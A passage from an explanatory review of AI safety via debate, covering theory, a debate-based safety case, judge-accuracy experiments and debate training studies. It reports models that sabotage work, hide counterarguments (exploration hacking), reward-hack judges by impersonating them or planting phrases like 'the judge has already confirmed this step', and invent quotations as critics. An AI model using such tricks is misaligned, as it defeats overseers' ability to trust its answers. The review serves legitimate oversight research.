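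Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say but can't inspect how the person decides. Judging the 1,000-step argument correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is sound, takes at least 800 such questions. These include the questions Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so the result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks one step but Bob has already gone through all 1,000.

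Cleverer rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of fragile arguments that are too long to search. Researchers would have to assume something more about human judgement or the debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the rival and has a single model prove its answer to the judge. As Li and colleagues explain, this also requires either a computation that stays correct when a small share of judgements are wrong or judgements that follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgement probably doesn't follow such a pattern.

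### Learning what the judge will accept

These protocols assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide, or can predict it well. In training, they may have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this learning as a series of questions. For each, Alice proposes an answer, the debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer, and the measure of success is how rarely Alice's answers are wrong.

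Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn. In one of their examples, the debaters know from the start the right answer to every question except one, but they don't know which argument the judge will accept on each new question. Opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, because a wrong answer can serve a debater who is trying only to win as well as the right one. Cooperating debaters can give the answers they know and learn the remaining one from the judge's verdict, so they are wrong at most once.

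Another of their examples shows how a poorly chosen reward can leave Bob with no reason to challenge errors. In the worst case for Bob, Alice is always right and he loses every debate, whatever he does. If he only wants to limit his losses in that case, a feeble challenge is as good as a strong one. Alice may then start with a wrong answer, meet no real opposition and never change it. On average, at least a quarter of her answers are wrong. The problem disappears if Bob's score excludes debates he could not have won. Alice then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however many questions there are.

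A judge's mistakes can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. When a program learns from examples and some are mislabelled, some methods can bring its error rate close to the share of wrong labels. For debate, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which every learner makes many more errors than the judge. Even when the debaters cooperate, the learner's errors grow in proportion to the judge's errors multiplied by a measure of how hard the problem is to learn. Experiments on debate have found that both human and AI judges make mistakes.

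Lechner and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong, so their results don't measure how often these failures would occur in real training. The case for cooperation also depends on both debaters wanting to reach the right answer, which an overseer can't assume.

### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained by debate. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. The paper considers an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, where the model might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results.

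The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people a week or two. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers no more than a small fraction of the time.
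3. The fraction does not grow too large once the company is using the model.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Theorems about debate support part of the second claim. They can show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would still have to show that the exhaustive debate reaches the truth. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out during training, but a bias that all of them share would not. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to get. They also worry that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, can't be defended step by step.

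The first claim needs evidence that the model has not held back during training. A model might avoid using a good counterargument in order to keep it hidden. Training would then never reward the counterargument, and the debates could settle into a pattern that looks stable but is not honest. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, such as training one debater further against a fixed opponent and checking whether the opponent's score falls. But they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

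To support the third claim, the company would keep running debates on the model's work and retraining the model while using it. This works only if the damage done before the next round of training is tolerable, which is why the fourth claim matters. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the ten wrong actions are part of a coordinated plan to do as much harm as possible. If ten such actions could cause a catastrophe, a low error rate is not enough. The argument doesn't cover settings in which a single bad action could be disastrous, and Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for those.

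A low error rate also does not ensure that the model's work is informative or balanced. A research paper can mislead readers with true statements, and Holland and colleagues (2026) observe that a correct verdict does not determine which true facts a debater selects. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the model's individual actions as well as the finished paper, but they acknowledge that this may miss errors that are harmful only in combination.

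They do not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify deploying a system that already exists. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to some others, because the sketch covers training and continued retraining during use. But the sketch mainly considers one hazard, sabotage by the model, and a company would also need to guard against others, such as researchers misusing the model or relying on it too heavily.

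## Does AI debate help a judge reach the right answer?

Developers can rely on debate only if judges usually pick the right side. The theorems can't establish this, because they assume the judge is competent. Experimenters have measured judges' accuracy using questions whose answers the experimenters know. In most of these tests, they tell existing models or people to argue for an answer, then count how often the judge is right. They don't train the debaters on the verdicts, so the tests don't show what debaters would learn if developers rewarded them for winning.

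### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges debates between people that lasted one or two turns, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read. Debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found a benefit with AI debaters too. Human judges who had not read the story answered correctly up to 88% of the time, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

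Quoting alone could produce gains this large. Suppose a judge who cannot read the story guesses right half the time, and 60% of the questions can each be settled by a single sentence from the story. If the honest debater always quotes that sentence and the judge guesses on the other questions, she will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. Her accuracy rises by 30 points, but she is no better at assessing arguments, and an honest helper who looked up the same sentences would have helped her just as much. Opposition may also help, since when one debater quotes a line out of context, the other can supply the context. The accuracy figure combines the effects of quoting and opposition.

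Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions. Some were about a text hidden from the judge, while others were about mathematics, coding, logic or images, and for these the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and equally strong or weaker models judged.

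Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But judges who saw a debate without the text did no better than judges who read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest one reason for this that is unrelated to debate's merits, which is that developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging an argument between two other models may be unfamiliar to them.

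In another part of the study, a model argued for the answer it preferred. When it argued alone, judges were equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a judge with one consultant accepts 85% of its answers, right or wrong, while a judge who also hears an opponent accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the two judges are about equally accurate, at 78% and 77%. If the model is right only half the time, the judge who hears both sides is more accurate, at 65% compared with 50%. Experiments that make half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer therefore make debate's advantage look larger than it would be with a model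 that is usually right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. One model wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, and software could check every answer.

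Judges were scored by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge who approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 75% accurate without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "right" verdicts and one for "wrong" verdicts. For "right" verdicts, precision P is the share of approved solutions that are right, recall R is the share of right solutions that the judge approves, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The F1 for "wrong" verdicts is calculated in the same way. The judge who approves everything scores 0.86 for "right" verdicts and 0 for "wrong" verdicts, for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

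Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in the three pairings where it helped. The table also shows the share of correct verdicts in which a review of transcripts found that the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, without critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
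| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Adding a second consultant did not have this effect on the programming tasks, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

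In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if a critic writes that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through the program with that input instead of just weighing the critic's opinion against the proposer's. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic.

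Both conditions failed together in those pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the failure of just one would make debate useless. Elasky and colleagues warn that their explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairings. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability may account for part of the difference.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and used the critic's opinion. A judge is needed because the critic may be dishonest, but the critic in this experiment was free to agree with a good solution and was not assigned to mislead anyone. The experiment shows that weaker judges can use a good critic, but it does not test whether they can resist one that tries to mislead them.

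Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Debaters in the theoretical protocols need many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but a judge can test a failing input for a program straight away. Rebuttals might matter more for objections that are harder to check, and Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether they help in training.

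### People as judges

Carro and colleagues split 507 human judges across five experiments. The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of them, who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one (35% of those who started out wrong), and four switched the other way (11% of those who started out right). If the debates had merely confused people, the two rates would have been similar.

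With only 92 people, though, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Two of the other experiments also had people read a debate and answer the question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. Chance can't easily explain a final score of 59% in a group that size, but about two in five judges still got the answer wrong.

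About half of the 92 started with a mistaken view of the general subject, such as believing that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised their accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Of the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and confidence after a debate was a useful guide to accuracy. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with about 61% of all judges in the same analysis. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and check the others further.

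Debate did not help most of the weaker AI judges. Five commercial models judged debates without instructions about what to believe, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the other three changed by about three points or less. Three small models with freely available weights all did worse after the debates, including Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

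Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions, while the human judges knew little about the technologies. This raises the retrieval problem again, because the human judges may have gained mainly by learning facts. But nobody verified these facts for them, whereas researchers had verified quotations in the experiments on hidden texts. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, judges had to decide whether to believe the debater who said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 or the one who denied that anyone had developed a reliable supersonic airliner.

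### Judges who already have an opinion

Few participants in that study can have cared much about the answers, because the technologies were unfamiliar. But overseers may have to judge subjects on which they hold firm views, as voters do when they hear a fact-check of their own party. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether scientific claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two AI advisers. The advisers could cite sources, and the participants could ask them questions.

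| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary gives the benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. They differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics, if anything, more accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

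Mainstream judges seem to have been easier to talk out of a correct answer than sceptics. When a consultant argued against an answer they had got right, mainstream judges kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Sceptics may have been more suspicious of the consultant, which would have protected them because the consultant was wrong half the time. The same suspicion would serve them less well with an adviser who was usually right.

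The study is a weaker test of prejudice than its design suggests. The sceptics began only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general views can't have had much effect on their initial judgements of the particular claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, which a person could accept or reject whatever they thought of official advice. The published version of the paper also covers climate change, and in it Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

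They also gave AI judges personas based on the human participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same model without a persona. It made little difference whether the debaters knew whom they were addressing. However, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold particular beliefs, and those judges did no better than people. They think these instructions may have overridden more of the models' knowledge than the personas did. So personas are not yet a dependable way to improve an AI judge.

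An overseer's strongest prior belief may be that the AI system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 British freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

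GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it, making the same mistake as a voter who reads too much into an opponent's silence.

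An opponent who points to the contrary evidence should help with this problem. In an extended version of the paper (2025), Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned a model about similar problems. Half first read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who read them did better on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, though the result matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

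Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, which is very different from reading two arguments. They knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped human judges more than an advanced model that argued for its own answer. The experiments by Rahman and Carro did not make this comparison, because their consultants argued for assigned answers and were wrong about half the time. The comparison that matters most in practice for human judges is therefore still missing.

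AI judges can be credulous too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools for checking another model's work. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence themselves. Unlike in a debate, nobody was there to challenge the note, but the result shows that a judge who can check a claim may still defer to someone else's word, as the judges did in Elasky's unsuccessful pairings.

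### Sincerity, style and speaking order

Even an attentive judge may respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to whether it is right. Debate can still work if those features help the honest side as often as the dishonest one, and it would work better if honest debaters were naturally more persuasive.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for such an advantage. They asked four models about 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions several times in different words, and treated a consistent answer as a belief. The models then debated these questions before a weaker AI judge. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed.

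The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a judge model is probably inclined to accept what another model believes. In the debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. When a different model compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether sincerity led the judge to the truth. If a debater sincerely believed a wrong answer, the advantage of sincerity would favor that answer.

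When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its beliefs, and let it choose a side to argue, it often chose the side the judge would like. Without such a description, models rarely abandoned their own position. The original debate proposal lets both models choose their answers, so a debater that knows the judge's prejudices may choose the answer the judge favors instead of the true one.

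In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how far style can sway people. Each of 369 participants read a debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a common bias in human judgement. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

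The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so style may matter less in an ordinary debate. They also rewrote only one side at a time, and the effects might cancel out if both debaters used the same styles. But these styles came from written instructions, and a debater trained to win might discover more effective ones. Relying on physical evidence seemed to protect some judges. People who cited it to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons, although they may have been more careful readers in the first place.

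Speaking order also matters, but experiments disagree about which position is better. When debaters took turns in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, who can answer the first speaker's latest argument and has the last word. In the detective stories used by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

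Designers can deal with this problem more easily than with style. If both debaters submit each speech at the same time, neither can reply to the other's latest speech before submitting their own. The judge can then read the debate in both orders, and if the verdict changes with the order, the judge is not responding to the arguments.

### When the debaters pull further ahead

Debate is meant for systems far more capable than their judges, but researchers can only test the gaps in ability that exist now. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led the same judges to somewhat more accurate verdicts, which is encouraging. Engels and colleagues (2025) found a discouraging trend in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including debate, a search for flaws hidden in code, and the party game Mafia. They measured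 ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the better one wins.

According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees, but every method became less successful as that system grew stronger. This trend and the one in Kenton and colleagues' study can both hold, because Engels and colleagues widened the gap, while Kenton and colleagues strengthened both debaters together, so the honest side improved along with the dishonest one.

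Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, where each system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage more reliable, but every stage has to work. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five stages of a five-stage chain succeed only 59% of the time.

### Whether a jury would do better

An overseer could use several judges instead of one, as courts often use several jurors. Carro and colleagues estimated the benefit for human judges by sorting 216 existing judgments into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the best result for human judges in the study. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%, so the weighting added only two correct groups.

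Voting improved on individual judges because their errors partly cancelled out, and the gain was about what arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 63% of the time. Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

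AI juries did not significantly improve on their members' first answers by voting, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told to start from either a correct or a mistaken view of the subject. When these judges discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give way, and they did so more often when their starting view was correct. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the correct view abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the mistaken view adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6% respectively.

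This may mean that wrong positions are more persuasive, which would count against debate. The judges with mistaken views may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly. The evidence from panels of three is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the judges' confidence. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring a uniform panel to reach a consensus made it less accurate.

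In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) explain why the mix of jurors matters so much. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might prevent this. Judges' average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger, because a debater can steer the argument towards the claims that judges get wrong.

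Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of false statements. A debater who picks a false statement at random will rarely fool her. But if he can choose among 50 false statements and predict her reaction to each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. With three jurors whose errors are independent, a majority would accept about 0.1% of false statements, and the chance that at least one of the 50 works would fall to about 6%. If all three wrongly accept the same statements, the chance stays at 64%.

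## What happens when debaters are copies of one model trained to win?

Most debaters in those experiments were models not trained to win debates. Training changes the arguments, because the model learns to do more of whatever makes the judge side with it. Irving and colleagues hoped it would learn to be honest, but it could also learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task well.

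Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 62% of the model's solutions, and each extra percentage point of accuracy would raise that figure by 0.7 points. Now suppose the model finds a phrase, such as "the judge has already confirmed this step", that gets 60% of its wrong solutions accepted. The judge now accepts 78% of its solutions. Without the phrase, the model would have to raise its accuracy by about 23 points to gain as much. With the phrase, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points, so the trick also weakens the model's incentive to get better at the task.

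A critic who exposed the trick would restore that incentive, but a critic trained to win might find tricks of its own.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran an early test, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model by having it debate copies of itself (self-play) about short stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's verdicts became more accurate. According to a talk about the research, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. But the experimenters assigned the sides, and a debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the model could learn to argue better but not to choose the right answer.

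### One model in both roles

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two roles, with different instructions for each. The solver writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic replies to it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so each role can gain only at the other's expense.

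The researchers updated the model from its experience in both roles but kept the judge fixed, so the judge never learned to resist new tricks. They used the right answers only to measure progress. The judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model solved slightly fewer at the start but soon overtook the judge.

When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included some impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

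The judge stayed reliable much longer with a critic. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example of the useful phrase, the coefficient would fall from 0.71 to 0.35. The table shows the solver's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
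|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The DeepMind team considered it more important that the solver kept its accuracy after the peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she can't stop training at that point.

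Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep the debates stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so it had less opportunity to pick up tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver reached its plateau about 40% of the way through and stayed there. Training a solver without a critic at the same slow rate would help show how much of the stability comes from slower training.

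Tricks for fooling the judge also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained solvers on a fifth of the problems, the solver rewarded for true answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for the solver rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a trick that works on one problem will often work on others, while a method for solving one problem may be useless for the next. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of harm.

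In another run, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. By the end of training, the reward had overridden the instruction, and the solver did about as well as one that had never received it. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether the reward could override a goal the model had acquired in earlier training, which is much harder to overcome than an instruction.

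### Keeping the critic under control

The reward also overrode good instructions. The researchers told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

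In preliminary experiments with no limit on length, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The researchers then penalised critics for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and used bold type for emphasis. The DeepMind team think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players. But a limit of 150 words may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

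The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Even so, the solver ended up more accurate than one trained with the same weak judge and no critic.

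Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further when the judge was weakened. The solver trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without rebuttals. Like the critic, the solver began using capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics, perhaps because it now had two conflicting accounts of the same step. Rebuttals did not help with the normal judge, which was already performing well without them.

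The solver and the critic are the same model, so the model that answers users' questions has also practised inventing quotations. A dishonest critic could therefore be a problem even if a developer plans to use only the solver's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also invent quotations outside the critic's role. The possibility deserves testing, because a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited in the DeepMind paper, found that reward hacking during training led to broader misalignment. Giving the critic its own weights would keep its training from changing the solver, but would take about twice as much memory.

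### Why other experiments came out differently

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to call every solution incomplete or incorrect in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

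The solver was able to keep improving as the judge got worse because a model can learn to be right as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If a bluffing critic cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right solutions and from 20% to 10% for wrong ones, the solver would lose most debates, but being right would still raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. It would learn more slowly because that gain was previously 70 points, and if the two rates ever met, it would learn nothing.

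A third group, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, studied the effect of pressure to win but did not train any models. They had models write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the solution the judge liked best out of, say, 20, and the critic likewise chose its most damaging critique. Choosing from a larger number imitates stronger training and is an inexpensive way to test whether answers get better as models get more persuasive.

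When there was no critic on programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the solver win more often but reduced its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques rather than random ones made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs.

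| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Solver's skill at the start | Slightly below the judge's 67% | Near the ceiling until the researchers shortened its reasoning | At most 60% on each problem chosen |
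| Source of pressure to win | Training in both roles | Training in both roles | Choosing the best of up to 20 attempts |
| Effect of pressure on the critic | Quibbles, but the judge stayed reliable | False objections that misled the judge | Little change in the solver's accuracy |

The solver's starting skill may explain much of the difference between the two training experiments. A critic facing a solver that is nearly always right has few real errors to find, so exaggeration is its main way to win. The DeepMind critic faced a solver that was wrong at least a quarter of the time. The length of each turn may matter too. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, or over 500 words, while the DeepMind critic had at most 150. Having the last word cannot fully explain the difference, because the DeepMind critic also had it in the two-turn debates.

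DeepMind's and Arcadia's results are harder to reconcile on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, an untrained critic was no better than no critic, but at Arcadia it provided nearly all the benefit. Both results could be right, because choosing among 20 attempts can only find answers the model was already fairly likely to write, while a solver in a long training run can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and keep exploiting it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training the critic might start to matter under stronger pressure. With only 28 problems, its study could also have missed a modest benefit from training.

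On five of the ten programming problems, choosing stronger critiques did help, because they more often gave a specific input on which the program failed. But in one published example, a strong critique persuaded the judge with a wrong calculation. The program calculates how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a network. In a simple case, the walk starts in the middle of three points in a row and ends once it has reached both ends. The correct average is 5 steps, but the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique worked through this case, also got 6, and left the judge inclined to accept the program. The strong critique got 4 and said the formula was broken, and the judge rejected the program outright.

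The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other end. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge did not notice. The verdict was correct because the critic happened to be attacking a bad program, and similarly confident but wrong arithmetic could have led the judge to reject a good one.

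In all three experiments, the solver had to give an answer that someone could check. Italian politicians seemed to respond to fact-checks partly by making fewer checkable claims, and a model trained to write research reports or policy advice could learn to do the same. If the judge rewarded this caution, the model would score well against critics without becoming more accurate. The DeepMind team considers tasks without a checkable answer the most important place to test debate next.

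### Are two copies really rivals?

The rewards make the solver and the critic opponents, but they have the same knowledge because they are the same model. If the solver gets a problem wrong because it learned a false theorem, the critic probably learned it too. A stronger incentive to find the error won't give the critic the knowledge to recognise it. Researchers call this tendency of two checkers to be wrong on the same cases correlated error.

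Suppose one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of errors. In general, the share that both miss is

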